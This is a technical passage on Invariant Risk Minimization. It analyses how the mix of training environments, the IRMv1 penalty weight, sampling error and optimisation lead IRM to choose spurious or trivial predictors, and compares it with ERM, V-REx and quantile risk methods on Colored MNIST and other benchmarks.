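For α = 0.1, T is 0.423, so IRM switches when the average β falls below 0.288 or rises above 0.712. Kamath and colleagues likewise report switches at about 0.29 and 0.71. Their main example (b̄ = 0.55) and the second pair of environments from Chen and colleagues (b̄ = 0.49) are both above T. Huh and Baidya's regression on angles is much further above its threshold, with b̄ = 0.9 and T = 0.265. In that problem, IRM would choose the stable-feature predictor only if the texture angle matched the label less than 27% of the time on average.

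T also determines where the positive extra solution does well. In environment e, its loss minus that of the stable-feature predictor is

½·w2·(T − b_e)

It is therefore the better predictor only where b_e is above T. IRM selects it if the average b_e across the training environments is above T, but a user needs to know whether b_e will be above T in the test environment.

The next table shows how T changes with the error rate of the stable feature. The last column is for the worst possible environment, where X2 is always the label's negative.

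| α | T | IRM switches at average β | Extra solution's weight on X2 | Loss of stable-feature predictor | Loss of extra solution at b_e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.431 | 0.133 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| 0.10 | 0.423 | 0.288 | 0.331 | 0.180 | 0.415 |
| 0.05 | 0.709 | 0.146 | 0.437 | 0.095 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.495 |

Just below the cutoff of α = 0.146, almost any imbalance in the environments leads IRM to select an extra solution, but that solution is close to the stable-feature predictor and does little damage. When the stable feature is very reliable, IRM selects the extra solution only if the spurious feature predicts the label almost perfectly in training, and the damage is then severe.

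The logistic loss also depends on the environments only through the average β. With α = 0.05, the positive extra solution has the lower loss when the average β is below 0.258. Kamath and colleagues report about 0.25. The threshold for the squared loss at the same α is 0.146, so IRM selects the extra solution for a wider range of training sets when it uses the logistic loss.

In the standardised family, any difference in b_e gives the same feasible set, so further variation affects which predictor is chosen only if it changes the average. Environments with correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 lead to the same choice as environments with 0.5 and 0.6, because both pairs average 0.55. People usually judge a set of environments by how much they differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* varies the strength of the spurious correlations across its training sets because IRM relies on that variation. *Is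 Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures diversity with a separation parameter that controls whether the invariant structure can be identified.

### Unequal weights

The IRM objective adds up the average loss of each environment, so an environment with a thousand examples counts as much as one with a million. If we average the loss over all examples instead, b̄ becomes an average weighted by environment size and shifts towards the correlations in the larger environments.

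Suppose α = 0.1 and the two training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.5, so b_e is 0.6 and 0. With equal weights, b̄ is 0.3 and IRM picks the stable-feature predictor. If we instead weight the environments by size and the first supplies 75% of the examples, b̄ is 0.45 and IRM picks the extra solution. The choice switches when the first environment's share reaches about 71%.

We could also choose the feasible predictor whose largest training loss is smallest. The positive extra solution is then chosen only if b_e is above T in every training environment. This rule selects the right predictor for Chen and colleagues' pair, because b_e is below T in the second environment. It still fails in Kamath and colleagues' main example, where the extra solution has the lower loss in both environments, so no weighting of the training losses can help.

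### Predictors that are not odd

T is the threshold for linear predictors, and the published switches also assume odd predictors. The two-bit problem has other feasible predictors, and including them changes which predictor is chosen when b̄ is near T. The following result is calculated from the definitions.

Any predictor on two bits is the sum of an odd part, w1·X1 + w2·X2, and an even part, c0 + c1·X1·X2. The even part has no covariance with the label, so it does not change E_e[fY], but it does add to E_e[f²]. It can therefore make a predictor feasible when its odd part alone would fail the test. The constraint holds for every β if

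w1² + w2² + c0² + c1² = a·w1

2a·(w1·w2 + c0·c1) = w2

Maximizing a·w1 + b̄·w2 under these two equations shows that the stable-feature predictor has the lowest loss in the whole feasible set exactly when

|b̄| ≤ |2a² − 1|/a

For α = 0.1, this limit is 0.35, which is lower than T. IRM therefore picks the stable-feature predictor only if the average β is between 0.325 and 0.675, a narrower range than Kamath and colleagues give. For example, β = 0.25 and β = 0.35 give b̄ = 0.4, which is above the limit. The predictor with outputs 0.85 at (1, 1), −0.85 at (−1, −1), 0.883 at (1, −1) and −0.439 at (−1, 1) is then feasible. Its total training loss is 0.358, compared with 0.360 for the stable-feature predictor and 0.368 for the positive extra solution.

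The same limit applies when a² is below ½ and the odd extra solutions do not exist. With α = 0.2, the limit is 0.467, so a sufficiently strong spurious feature can still enter the chosen predictor, though this lowers the training loss only slightly. At b̄ = 0.8, the best feasible predictor has an average loss of 0.317, compared with 0.320 for the stable-feature predictor. With α = 0.25, as in the 2019 version of Colored MNIST, the limit is 1, so no mix of environments causes this failure.

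### Environments drawn at random

People rarely choose the correlations in their training environments. They collect data from whatever hospitals or countries they can reach, so it makes sense to treat b_e as random. The probabilities below are calculated from the rule for linear predictors, with equal weights.

Suppose each b_e is uniform between −1 and 1, so the spurious feature is equally likely to correlate positively or negatively with the label. With two environments, the possible pairs fill a square of area 4. The pairs with |b̄| > T form two triangles in opposite corners, with a total area of 4(1 − T)². The probability that IRM selects an extra solution is therefore (1 − T)², which is 8% for α = 0.05, 33% for α = 0.1 and 74% for α = 0.14.

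The next table gives this probability for α = 0.1, with three ranges for b_e.

| b_e uniform between | 2 environments | 5 environments | 10 environments | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 33% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 and 1 | 64% | 72% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As we add environments, b̄ approaches the mean of the distribution they come from. If that mean is between −T and T, more environments make the right choice more likely. In the second row the mean is 0.5, which is above T, so more environments make the wrong choice more likely. In the third row every possible b_e is above T, so the choice is always wrong.

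The second and third rows are probably closer to most real problems, because a shortcut tends to have the same sign wherever people collect data. In nearly every country, cows stand on grass more often than camels do. To bring the average down, someone would have to look for places where the shortcut fails or reverses.

### A similar threshold for ERM

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studies the two-bit problem under different names, and analyzes ERM rather than IRM. In the notation used so far, ERM with logistic loss and a ridge penalty on the weights starts to classify by the spurious feature alone exactly when b̄ is above a.

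With squared loss and no ridge penalty, the threshold is the same. The ERM weights on X1 and X2 are then proportional to a(1 − b̄²) and b̄(1 − a²), and for positive correlations the X2 weight is larger exactly when b̄ > a.

IRM's threshold T is lower than ERM's threshold a, because T = a√(2a² − 1) and the square root is less than 1 when the stable feature is imperfect. With α = 0.1, IRM selects the extra solution from b̄ = 0.423, while ERM begins to follow the sign of X2 at b̄ = 0.8. ERM's classifications change when it crosses its threshold, but an extra solution always classifies by the sign of X1, and X2 affects only its confidence.

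Li separates this switch in training from failure in a test environment. After the switch, ERM's error rate minus that of the rule "follow X1" is ½(a − b_test), so ERM does worse only if b_test is below a. It does worse than chance only if b_test is negative. The loss difference for the extra solution has the same form, with T in place of a. In both cases, the choice does harm only if the training average and the test environment's value are on opposite sides of the same number.

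Li illustrates this with a = 0.55 and b̄ = 0.8. As the sample grows, ERM converges to the rule that follows the spurious feature. In a test environment with b_test = −0.3, this rule has an error rate of 65%, compared with 22.5% for the invariant rule, which follows X1. If b_test is 0.7, the same classifier has an error rate of 15%, which is lower than the invariant rule's.

### Two environments with different slopes

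The selection rule is especially simple when the variances are fixed. In the regression with changing slopes, X2 is b_e times the label plus noise with variance 1, and there can be two extra solutions when there are two slopes. The average loss again determines which solution is chosen, but the condition is different.

Let V be the variance of the label. X1 has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1 in the equation for Y, so it explains a share 1/V of the label's variance. The constraint in environment e is

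(w1² + w2² − w1) + b_e·w2·(2w1 − V) + b_e²·V·w2² = 0

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's and dividing by w2 and the difference in slopes gives

w1 + V·w2·b̄ = V/2

where b̄ is now the average slope. The left-hand side is also the average of E_e[fY] over the two environments. Every extra solution therefore has an average loss of V/4, whatever its weights are. The stable-feature predictor has a loss of (V − 1)/2, which is higher exactly when V > 2. So with equal weights, an extra solution, if one exists, has the lower loss exactly when X1 explains less than half of the label's variance.

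With V = 3 and slopes of 1 and 2, X1 explains a third of the variance. The table shows the losses, including those in a test environment with a slope of −1.

| Predictor (w1, w2) | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Average | Test, slope −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| (1.048, 0.100) | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 1.217 |
| (−0.704, 0.490) | 1.117 | 0.383 | 0.750 | 4.745 |

One of the two extra solutions, (1.048, 0.100), is close to the stable-feature predictor, and the other gives the stable feature a negative weight. When the environments are weighted equally, both solutions have exactly the same average loss, so the IRM objective does not favor either. If the environment with slope 1 has 60% of the weight, the average losses are 0.765 for the first solution and 0.823 for the second, and IRM selects the first. If the environment with slope 2 has 60%, the losses are 0.735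 and 0.677, and IRM selects the second, whose test loss is almost five times that of the stable-feature predictor. IRM never selects the stable-feature predictor, because the first solution has a lower loss in both environments.

The same happens in Rosenfeld and colleagues' classification model when there are too few environments. Their feasible predictor that uses spurious features has lower risk than the best stable-only predictor in every training environment, so no weighting of the environments would make IRM select the stable-only one.

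### Changing weights that happen to agree

IRM can also keep an unstable feature because its instability does not appear in the training environments. Choraria and colleagues model this with the regression on uncorrelated inputs. For each environment, they draw the weight of every changing input independently and uniformly from a finite set.

If the set has k values, n environments all draw the same value u with probability k^(1−n), since each environment after the first has a 1/k chance of matching it. With two possible values, this is 50% for two environments and about 6% for five. When all the environments match, adding u·X2 to any feasible predictor that ignores X2 raises both E_e[f²] and E_e[fY] by u² in every training environment. The predictor remains feasible and its loss falls by u²/2, so IRM selects a predictor that uses X2 unless u is zero.

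Coincidences are much more likely with many inputs. Suppose there are 31 changing inputs with two possible weights each, and six environments. Each input has a 1/32 chance of looking stable, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. These coincidences are harmless if the environments include the special one in Choraria and colleagues' first lemma, where all the changing weights are zero. A changing input with the same weight in every environment must then have a weight of zero, so IRM gains nothing by keeping it.

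Keeping such an input is sometimes better than dropping it. If the possible weights are 1 and −1, keeping X2 with the weight seen in training adds 0 or 2 to the loss in a new environment, depending on that environment's weight. Dropping X2 always adds 0.5, which is better on average. But if the possible weights are 1 and 2, keeping X2 adds at most 0.5, while dropping it adds 0.5 or 2. Keeping X2 is better in this case because its weight never changes enough to make it misleading.

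Choraria and colleagues therefore look for agreement deliberately. In their partitioned method, they train only on environments that resemble a reference environment, so that an input whose weight matches within the group passes the invariance test. Their theorem assumes an oracle that reports whether an environment's weights differ from the reference in at most δ places. A group of N environments then shares the weight of interest with probability at least

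(p/(p + 1))^N, where p = (c − 1 − δ)·r/δ

Here c is the number of inputs, and every other changing weight has more than r times as many possible values as the weight of interest. With c = 32, δ = 5 and r = 2, the bound falls from 76% for three environments to 40% for ten, because each added environment may be a mismatch that the oracle did not detect.

### House prices by decade

Choraria and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. Each example is a house with 32 numerical features, and each environment is a decade of construction. They trained linear models on houses built from 1910 to 1970 and tested them on four later decades, assuming that the factors affecting prices shift gradually. For the partitioned method, they dropped the two oldest decades. They also tried a version called conditioning, which computes the loss on all six training decades but applies the constraint only to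 the last four of them.

The errors below are mean squared errors over five random seeds, with prices scaled to unit variance.

| Method | Decades in the loss | Decades in the constraint | Average test error | Worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | None | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | None | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Conditioned IRM | 1910–1970 | 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |
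| Partitioned IRM | 1930–1970 | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

With all six decades, IRM did worse than ERM on both measures. Removing the two oldest decades from the constraint lowered IRM's average error by 0.032, and removing them from the loss as well lowered it by another 0.063. About two thirds of the improvement came from changing the data in the loss, and removing the same decades also improved ERM.

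On the same four decades, partitioned IRM had an average error of 0.427 and ERM had 0.431, a difference smaller than the variation between IRM's seeds. The constraint did reduce the error in the worst decade, from 0.963 to 0.873. These results come from one data set divided in one way, but the choice of decades affected the average error more than the choice between ERM and IRM.

A second experiment on shifts over time gave smaller differences. Choraria and colleagues trained a language model to label technical terms in computer science papers published before 2010, and tested it on later ones. IRM was 79.5% accurate when the constraint covered all the training years and 81.2% when it covered only 1990 to 2009. ERM, trained on all the years, was 80.0% accurate.

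### Choosing between two invariant predictors

The mix of environments can affect which predictor is chosen even when the head is unrestricted and every feasible predictor is invariant. In Kamath and colleagues' problem with two stable features, the choice is between 0.3·X1, with a loss of 0.47, and 0.3·X2, with a loss of 0.47 + 0.09·θ_e.

The second loss varies because X2 takes the values −1 and 1 with probability ⅓ − θ_e each and is otherwise 0. The average of (0.3·X2)² is therefore 0.06 − 0.18·θ_e. A feasible predictor with a smaller average square has a higher loss, so the second loss rises with θ_e. When θ_e is high, X2 is usually 0 and carries little information about the label, although its relation to the label has not changed.

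IRM picks 0.3·X2 exactly when the average θ_e in training is negative. Since θ_e lies between −1/6 and 1/3, this choice lowers the loss by at most 0.015 but can raise it by almost 0.03 in a new environment. If we draw θ_e uniformly from its range, IRM makes this choice with probability 2/9 when there are two training environments. The probability falls with more environments because the mean of θ_e is positive.

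Kamath and colleagues checked all 511 non-empty subsets of the nine possible inputs by computer and found 37 whose average label does not depend on θ_e. Only six of these subsets have a non-zero average, and each of the six is defined by X1 alone or by X2 alone. For almost any set of two or more training environments, every feasible predictor therefore uses at most one of the two features.

A stricter test of the label's conditional distribution would not change this choice, because both predictors would pass it. If θ_e is negative in every training environment, 0.3·X2 has the lower loss in each one, so minimizing the worst training loss also selects it. Avoiding this choice requires some knowledge of how X2 might be distributed in other environments.

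## From the exact constraint to penalised training on samples

So far the constraint has been exact, with true averages over each environment. In practice, people replace the constraint with the IRMv1 penalty, estimate the averages from a sample, and use gradient descent to look for the minimum. Training can then fail in two ways. It may find the minimum, but the minimum is an extra solution, which is a fault of the feasible set. Or the stable-feature predictor may be the best feasible predictor, but training doesn't reach it because of a fault in optimisation or sampling.

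### A larger penalty can increase reliance on the spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues found that the IRMv1 minimum moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the positive extra solution as λ grows in their main two-bit example, where α = 0.1 and β takes the values 0.2 and 0.25. The table gives points along this path, calculated from the objective.

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Total training loss | Test loss, β = 0.9 |
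|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 0.690 | 0.248 | 0.311 | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 0.671 | 0.275 | 0.312 | 0.328 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.323 | 0.317 | 0.374 |
| No limit (extra solution) | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.382 |

Every increase in λ raises the weight on X2 and the test loss, so increasing λ to be safe makes the predictor worse.

The path is slow because the ERM predictor barely violates the constraint. Its difference E_e[f²] − E_e[fY] has a magnitude of about 0.0013 in each environment, so its total penalty is 0.0000035·λ. In the original setting, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1 and 0.2, its penalty is 0.0036·λ, about a thousand times larger, and the stable-feature predictor has a lower objective than the ERM predictor once λ exceeds about 87. A value of λ that is large enough in one problem may therefore have almost no effect in another.

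Kamath and colleagues computed the path by listing all the odd stationary points and comparing them, because the IRMv1 objective can be non-convex even with squared loss, and standard optimisers sometimes stop at a local minimum.

### Several minima and the pull of zero

In Huh and Baidya's regression on angles, the four predictors that satisfy the exact constraint are isolated points, so each is a local optimum of the constrained problem. When Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting weights with a penalty weight of 50,000, the starting point largely determined where each run ended, and most runs did not reach the stable-feature predictor.

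A short calculation explains why zero attracts so many runs. On the line w2 = 0, the objective in each environment is

½(1 + w1² − 2a·w1) + λ·w1²·(w1 − a)²

and its derivative is

(w1 − a)·(1 + 2λ·w1·(2w1 − a))

The first factor gives the stable-feature predictor, w1 = a. If λ is greater than 4/a², the second factor gives a second minimum, near w1 = 1/(2λa) when λ is large. In this regression a = 0.75, so the threshold is only 7.1. At λ = 50,000 the second minimum is at w1 = 0.00001, which is effectively zero.

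Leaving this minimum is hard because the penalty rises much faster than the loss falls. Even along the easiest route, the penalty rises to about 12, while the average loss could fall by only 0.56 on Huh and Baidya's scale.

The training schedule of Arjovsky and colleagues reduces this problem by keeping λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps before raising it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. Since a cannot exceed 1, the threshold 4/a² is at least 4, so this line has no second minimum during the first phase and the weights can grow. But Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 often fell back to zero even when they applied the penalty only late in training.

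They also tried the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to enforce constraints without a huge penalty weight. It adds a term proportional to each environment's violation and keeps increasing that term's coefficient while the violation lasts. A penalty weight of about 10 is then enough. This is only a little above 7.1, so the trap at zero almost disappears.

### Estimated correlations

The predictor w1·X1 satisfies the constraint only if w1 equals the correlation between X1 and the label in every environment. Even if the true correlations are equal, their estimates from finite samples will differ slightly.

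Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments that have α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The exact constraint selects 0.5·X1. To imitate sampling error, they change the pairs (α, β) to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). Only the zero predictor is then feasible. An error of 0.005 in α is typical with about 7,500 examples per environment.

With only the first two of these environments, a non-zero linear solution still exists, because two equations in two weights can have a common solution. But its weights are 0.397 and −0.081 instead of 0.5 and 0. The third environment adds an equation that this solution doesn't satisfy.

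IRMv1 tolerates small violations of the constraint if λ is moderate. Kamath and colleagues found that the exact and perturbed environments gave similar predictors for small λ, but as λ increased, the perturbed environments abruptly gave the zero predictor. In the perturbed environments, 0.5·X1 has a total loss 0.374 below that of the zero predictor but a penalty of 0.000051·λ, so its objective is higher once λ passes about 7,300. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ would have to grow with the sample size at a suitable rate for IRMv1 to approach the answer for the true distributions.

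Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analyse a version that builds in this tolerance. Instead of requiring each derivative to be zero, they require the average squared derivative over the environments to be at most ε, and then minimise the loss. They consider a finite set H of candidate predictors, and their main bound on the number of samples has the form

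(16·L⁴/ε²)·log(2|H|/δ)

where L is the largest possible size of the derivative for a single example, |H| is the number of candidates and δ is the probability of failure. For linear and polynomial models with enough environments, the chosen predictor is then within a distance proportional to √ε of the invariant one. Halving that distance means dividing ε by 4, which takes 16 times as many samples.

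ERM needs no such tolerance, but in these models it converges to a biased predictor however much data it gets. If the mean of the label given all the inputs is the same in every environment, both methods converge to the same predictor, and neither has a clear advantage. Ahuja and colleagues found the same pattern in four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better than ERM on the three where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. In the fourth, colour and label were correlated because of how the examples were selected, and neither method was clearly better.

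This analysis addresses sampling but does not fix the feasible set. In Kamath and colleagues' main example, the ERM predictor has an average squared derivative of 0.0000017. A sampling error of 0.005 in α can produce a squared derivative of about 0.000025. Any ε large enough to allow for that error therefore also admits the ERM predictor, so relaxed IRM returns ERM. A smaller ε would move the answer towards the extra solution.

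Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing unrestricted IRM instead, by requiring only that no head lower the loss by more than ε in any environment. In their main example, the best free head lowers the extra solution's loss by at most 0.007, so ε would have to be below 0.007 to exclude it. They leave open how to implement the relaxed constraint.

A flexible network can also fail in the opposite way, by memorising the training labels. Then f = Y on every training example, so the sample averages of f² and fY are equal in every environment, and the penalty is zero whatever features the network used.

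### Networks trained on Colored MNIST

Kamath and colleagues tested whether the two-bit failure also appears in trained networks. They used the architecture from the 2019 paper, a small fully connected network that receives the red and green channels of a 14 × 14 image, and trained it for 501 steps with squared loss. They ran each method 100 times with random hyperparameters and training splits. The 2019 paper had selected the IRMv1 network with the best worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments, which gives IRMv1 an advantage because test data are not available in a real application. Kamath and colleagues instead compared the whole range of runs and marked the one with the lowest training objective.

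In the original setting, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, though still slightly above the stable-feature predictor's 0.375. But the run with the lowest IRMv1 objective did notably worse than the zero predictor, whose loss is 0.5. The extra linear solutions do not exist in this setting, so that gap comes from optimisation or sampling.

In the failure setting, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ERM. For both methods, the runs with the lowest training objectives had test losses of about 0.5. The exact calculation gives lower losses, 0.304 for ERM and 0.382 for IRM, and the predicted gap in ERM's favour did not appear in the trained networks.

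One possible reason is that shape and colour are entangled in the image. Kamath and colleagues therefore built a split network, with one branch for the grey image and another for the colour. Each branch outputs a single number and a small layer combines the two, which makes the setup closer to the two-bit problem. They also swapped the roles of the features, so that colour was stable and the digit spurious. IRMv1's failure was clearest with both changes. The failure was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

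Huh and Baidya trained convolutional networks on two image versions of their angle problem and on two versions of Colored MNIST, with ten random starts each. The penalty method used λ = 10,000. The oracle is ERM trained on data where the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label. Each cell gives the training risk, then the test risk, measured as squared error in the regression and logistic loss elsewhere.

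| Task | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1, penalty method | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles, regression | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.16, 1.37 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.62 |
| Angles, classification | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.24, 1.16 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.51 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.36, 1.44 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.69 |
| Colored MNIST, reliable digit | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.73 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.17, 0.47 |

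The penalty method gave the zero predictor on every task, with a squared error of 1 in the regression and a logistic loss of 0.69. This is an optimisation failure, because the stable-feature predictor is also feasible and has a much lower loss.

The augmented Lagrangian method avoided the zero solution. In the regression, the network it trained had a training loss of 0.23 and a test loss of 0.62. These lie between the losses of ERM (0.153 and 1.199) and those of the positive extra solution (0.288 and 0.500), as one would expect if training was moving from ERM towards the extra solution and had not fully met the constraint. The stable-feature predictor has a much higher training loss of 0.438.

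In the last task, Huh and Baidya report that the digit matches the label 90% of the time. But their oracle reached 94% accuracy, which is not possible at that rate if colour is uninformative, so the true rate was probably closer to 95%. This matters because, with logistic loss, the extra solution exists only if the digit is wrong less than about 8.3% of the time. At a 5% error rate and the reported colour rates, the extra solution would have a training risk of 0.119 and a test risk of 0.522, and the stable-feature predictor 0.199 for both. The network's training risk of 0.17 and test risk of 0.47 again fall between those of the two predictors. This is evidence that the feasible set affects real training, though it comes from one architecture.

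In the original version of Colored MNIST, the test risk of 0.69 is no better than that of a predictor that always outputs zero. This result bears on optimisation, because there is no extra linear solution that could explain it.

Huh and Baidya also tested IRMv1 on two-class versions of two photographic benchmarks, where its test accuracies were 74% and 38%, compared with 75% and 39% for ERM. They attribute the lack of improvement to environments that barely overlap.

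### What accuracy can hide

Predictors with w1 greater than |w2| all follow the sign of X1, so they have the same accuracy as one another in every environment. In the two-bit failure case, this is true of the ERM predictor, the stable-feature predictor and the positive extra solution, even though their test losses differ.

The trained networks show the same effect. On Colored MNIST with the reliable digit, IRMv1 with the augmented Lagrangian method was 93% accurate in training and 91% in the test environment. Its test accuracy is close to the oracle's 94%, but its test risk is twice the oracle's.

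Risk can also fail to show that a predictor relies on colour. In the original version, the penalty method had the same risk as the zero predictor, but its accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in the test environment, with large differences between runs. Although its outputs were almost zero, their sign still followed the colour in many runs.

### The linear unit tests of 2021

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* moved the evaluation to linear problems with five stable and five spurious dimensions. It used three basic problems, each also in a "scrambled" version that mixes the inputs with a random rotation. By default, each problem had three environments with 10,000 examples each. For every method, the researchers tried 20 hyperparameter settings, picked the best on validation data from the training environments, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

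IRMv1 came close to the oracle only on the first problem, a larger version of the 2019 regression. Its average squared error was 11.2, compared with 10.4 for the oracle and 13.4 for ERM. On the other two problems, the oracle made no errors, but IRMv1 was wrong 45% and 49% of the time, slightly more often than ERM.

These two failures have different causes. One problem imitates the cows and camels example, with a tiny stable signal and a large spurious one. Using the stable signal requires very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach, so this failure comes mainly from optimisation. In the other problem, each environment has its own spurious direction, and three environments are too few to rule out all predictors that use the spurious dimensions. With about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, IRMv1 came close to the oracle. This failure therefore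 comes from the feasible set, consistent with the kind of environment count that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent test, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trains a linear classifier on sentence representations from DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stay fixed. It creates shortcuts in three ways: the label determines which marker words appear in the text, a hidden variable influences both the label and the markers, or the selection of examples links the label to a property such as text length. Each shortcut varies in strength between two training environments and reverses in the test environment. The table shows test accuracy for ERM and then IRMv1 with λ = 100.

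| Source of the shortcut | Amazon book reviews | AG News | IMDB genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 12%, 67% | 42%, 80% | 15%, 73% |
| Hidden variable | 50%, 64% | 24%, 70% | 62%, 69% |
| Selection | 54%, 72% | 76%, 84% | 21%, 70% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower on data like the training data. In a test on short biographies, where gender was the shortcut for profession, it raised average test accuracy from 43% to 79%.

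These results are consistent with the two-bit failure. For the shortcuts that the label generates, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels so that the text would not be too informative. In the two-bit problem, a stable feature with a 20% error rate is too noisy for linear extra solutions to exist. The researchers also chose λ by accuracy on the shifted data, which favoured IRMv1.

Their search over λ includes runs without label noise, where the advantage is smaller. For the label-generated shortcut on AG News, ERM reached 81% without noise, while IRMv1 reached 81% at λ = 75 but only 73% at λ = 100 and 68% at λ = 125. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 31% and IRMv1 at λ = 100 rose to 81%. This is what the two-bit problem would lead us to expect, since IRM can help most when the stable feature is noisy. But these are accuracies from a four-class task, so they can't show whether extra solutions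 are the cause. In the same search, ERM beat every IRMv1 setting in all 12 combinations of data set and noise level for the hidden-variable shortcut, although the researchers write that IRMv1 consistently won.

In another experiment, they tested reliance on a shortcut directly by inserting actors' names into film reviews, with one name usually in positive reviews and another in negative ones, and then changing the names at test time. ERM's accuracy was 87% when the name agreed with the review and 57% when it was misleading. For IRMv1 with λ = 100, the figures were 73% and 67%. Accuracy over all the test conditions was 74% for ERM and fell to 70% with λ = 100, whereas λ = 10 gave 75% but left most of the reliance in place. At λ = 100, a misleading name raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5 points, so the penalty had reversed the name's effect there rather than removing it.

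*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) shows how the choice of environments affects IRM on the original Colored MNIST problem. In the test environment with β = 0.9, ERM was 17% accurate. IRM was 67% accurate when trained on β = 0.1 and 0.2, and 72% when trained on β = 0.2 and 0.8. In the exact analysis, IRM selects the stable-feature predictor, with 75% accuracy, for both pairs, so the difference is evidence about the effects of optimisation and sampling. The second pair is also much easier because colour agrees with the label half the time on average, so exact ERM on the pooled data would already give colour no weight.

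In synthetic experiments, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* varied how clearly the environments separate stable from spurious features. With 2,000 examples, increasing the separation from zero to 0.8 raised accuracy on the worst group of examples from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM. IRM is meant to exploit this separation, but its lead over ERM was already 7 points at zero separation and grew to only 8.

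IRM's gains are less certain with naturally occurring environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, summarises a 2021 study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM gave little improvement over ERM on naturally occurring data, and its performance depended on the sample size and on how common and how strong the shortcut was. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that IRM did better in the same study when the researchers built environments that differed in how often a known shortcut appeared than when they used existing genres of text.

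## Replacement constraints tested on the same two-feature problems

Several methods replace IRM's scalar test with another constraint or add a second one. Two problems from the earlier sections are enough to distinguish these methods. In the main example from the standardised family, with a = 0.8 and b_e equal to 0.6 and 0.5, linear-head IRM selects an extra solution. In the 2019 regression, with σ² equal to 10 and 20, it selects the stable-feature predictor. The correct predictors, written as weight pairs (w1, w2), are (0.8, 0) and (1, 0) respectively.

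The two problems differ in their label noise, the part of Y that X1 does not explain. The variance of this noise is the same in every environment of the first problem but doubles between the environments of the second. Unless a source is named, the results below were calculated with exact constraints and true averages, so any failure comes from the constraint, not from training.

### Equal risk

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a penalty on the variance of the training losses across environments. Chen and colleagues explain that it derives from minimising the worst loss over weighted combinations of the environments, where some weights may be negative. The exact version considers only predictors with the same loss in every training environment and picks the one with the lowest loss.

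In the standardised family, the loss is

L_e(f) = ½(1 + w1² + w2² − 2a·w1) + b_e·w2·(a·w1 − 1)

The loss is equal across environments only if w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/a. In the second case, the loss is ½(1/a² − 1 + w2²). When a = 0.8, this is at least 0.281, while the stable-feature predictor has a loss of 0.180, so the equal-risk constraint selects the stable-feature predictor. The mix of environments cannot change this choice, because each admitted predictor has the same loss in every environment. In the two-bit problem, allowing predictors that are not odd does not change the choice either.

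Two effects can cancel here, as in the scalar test, but the loss contains E_e[f²] − 2E_e[fY] instead of E_e[f²] − E_e[fY]. The effects therefore cancel only when the weight on X1 is twice as large, 1.25 instead of 0.625, and a predictor with that weight predicts too poorly to be selected.

For the 2019 regression, it helps to write out the prediction error:

Y − f = (1 − w1 − w2)·X1 + (1 − w2)·(label noise) − w2·(noise in X2)

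The first two variables have variance σ² and the last has variance 1, so

L_e(f) = ½[σ²·((1 − w1 − w2)² + (1 − w2)²) + w2²]

This risk is equal at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if both squares inside the inner bracket are zero, which gives w2 = 1 and w1 = 0. Requiring equal risk therefore selects f = X2, which uses only the spurious feature. Its error is the noise in X2, which has constant variance. The error of f = X1 is the label noise, whose variance changes with σ². At σ² = 0.1, f = X2 still has a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for predicting zero and 0.05 for f = X1.

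In this example, the causal predictor's risk differs between environments, which violates an assumption that Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) state in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. Their method minimises a high quantile of the loss over environments, and as the quantile approaches 1 it converges to the equal-risk predictor with the lowest loss. They prove that in a linear model this is the causal predictor if its risk is the same in every environment and a further condition on the covariances holds. They add that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs the equal-risk assumption, whereas methods that compare conditional means do not.

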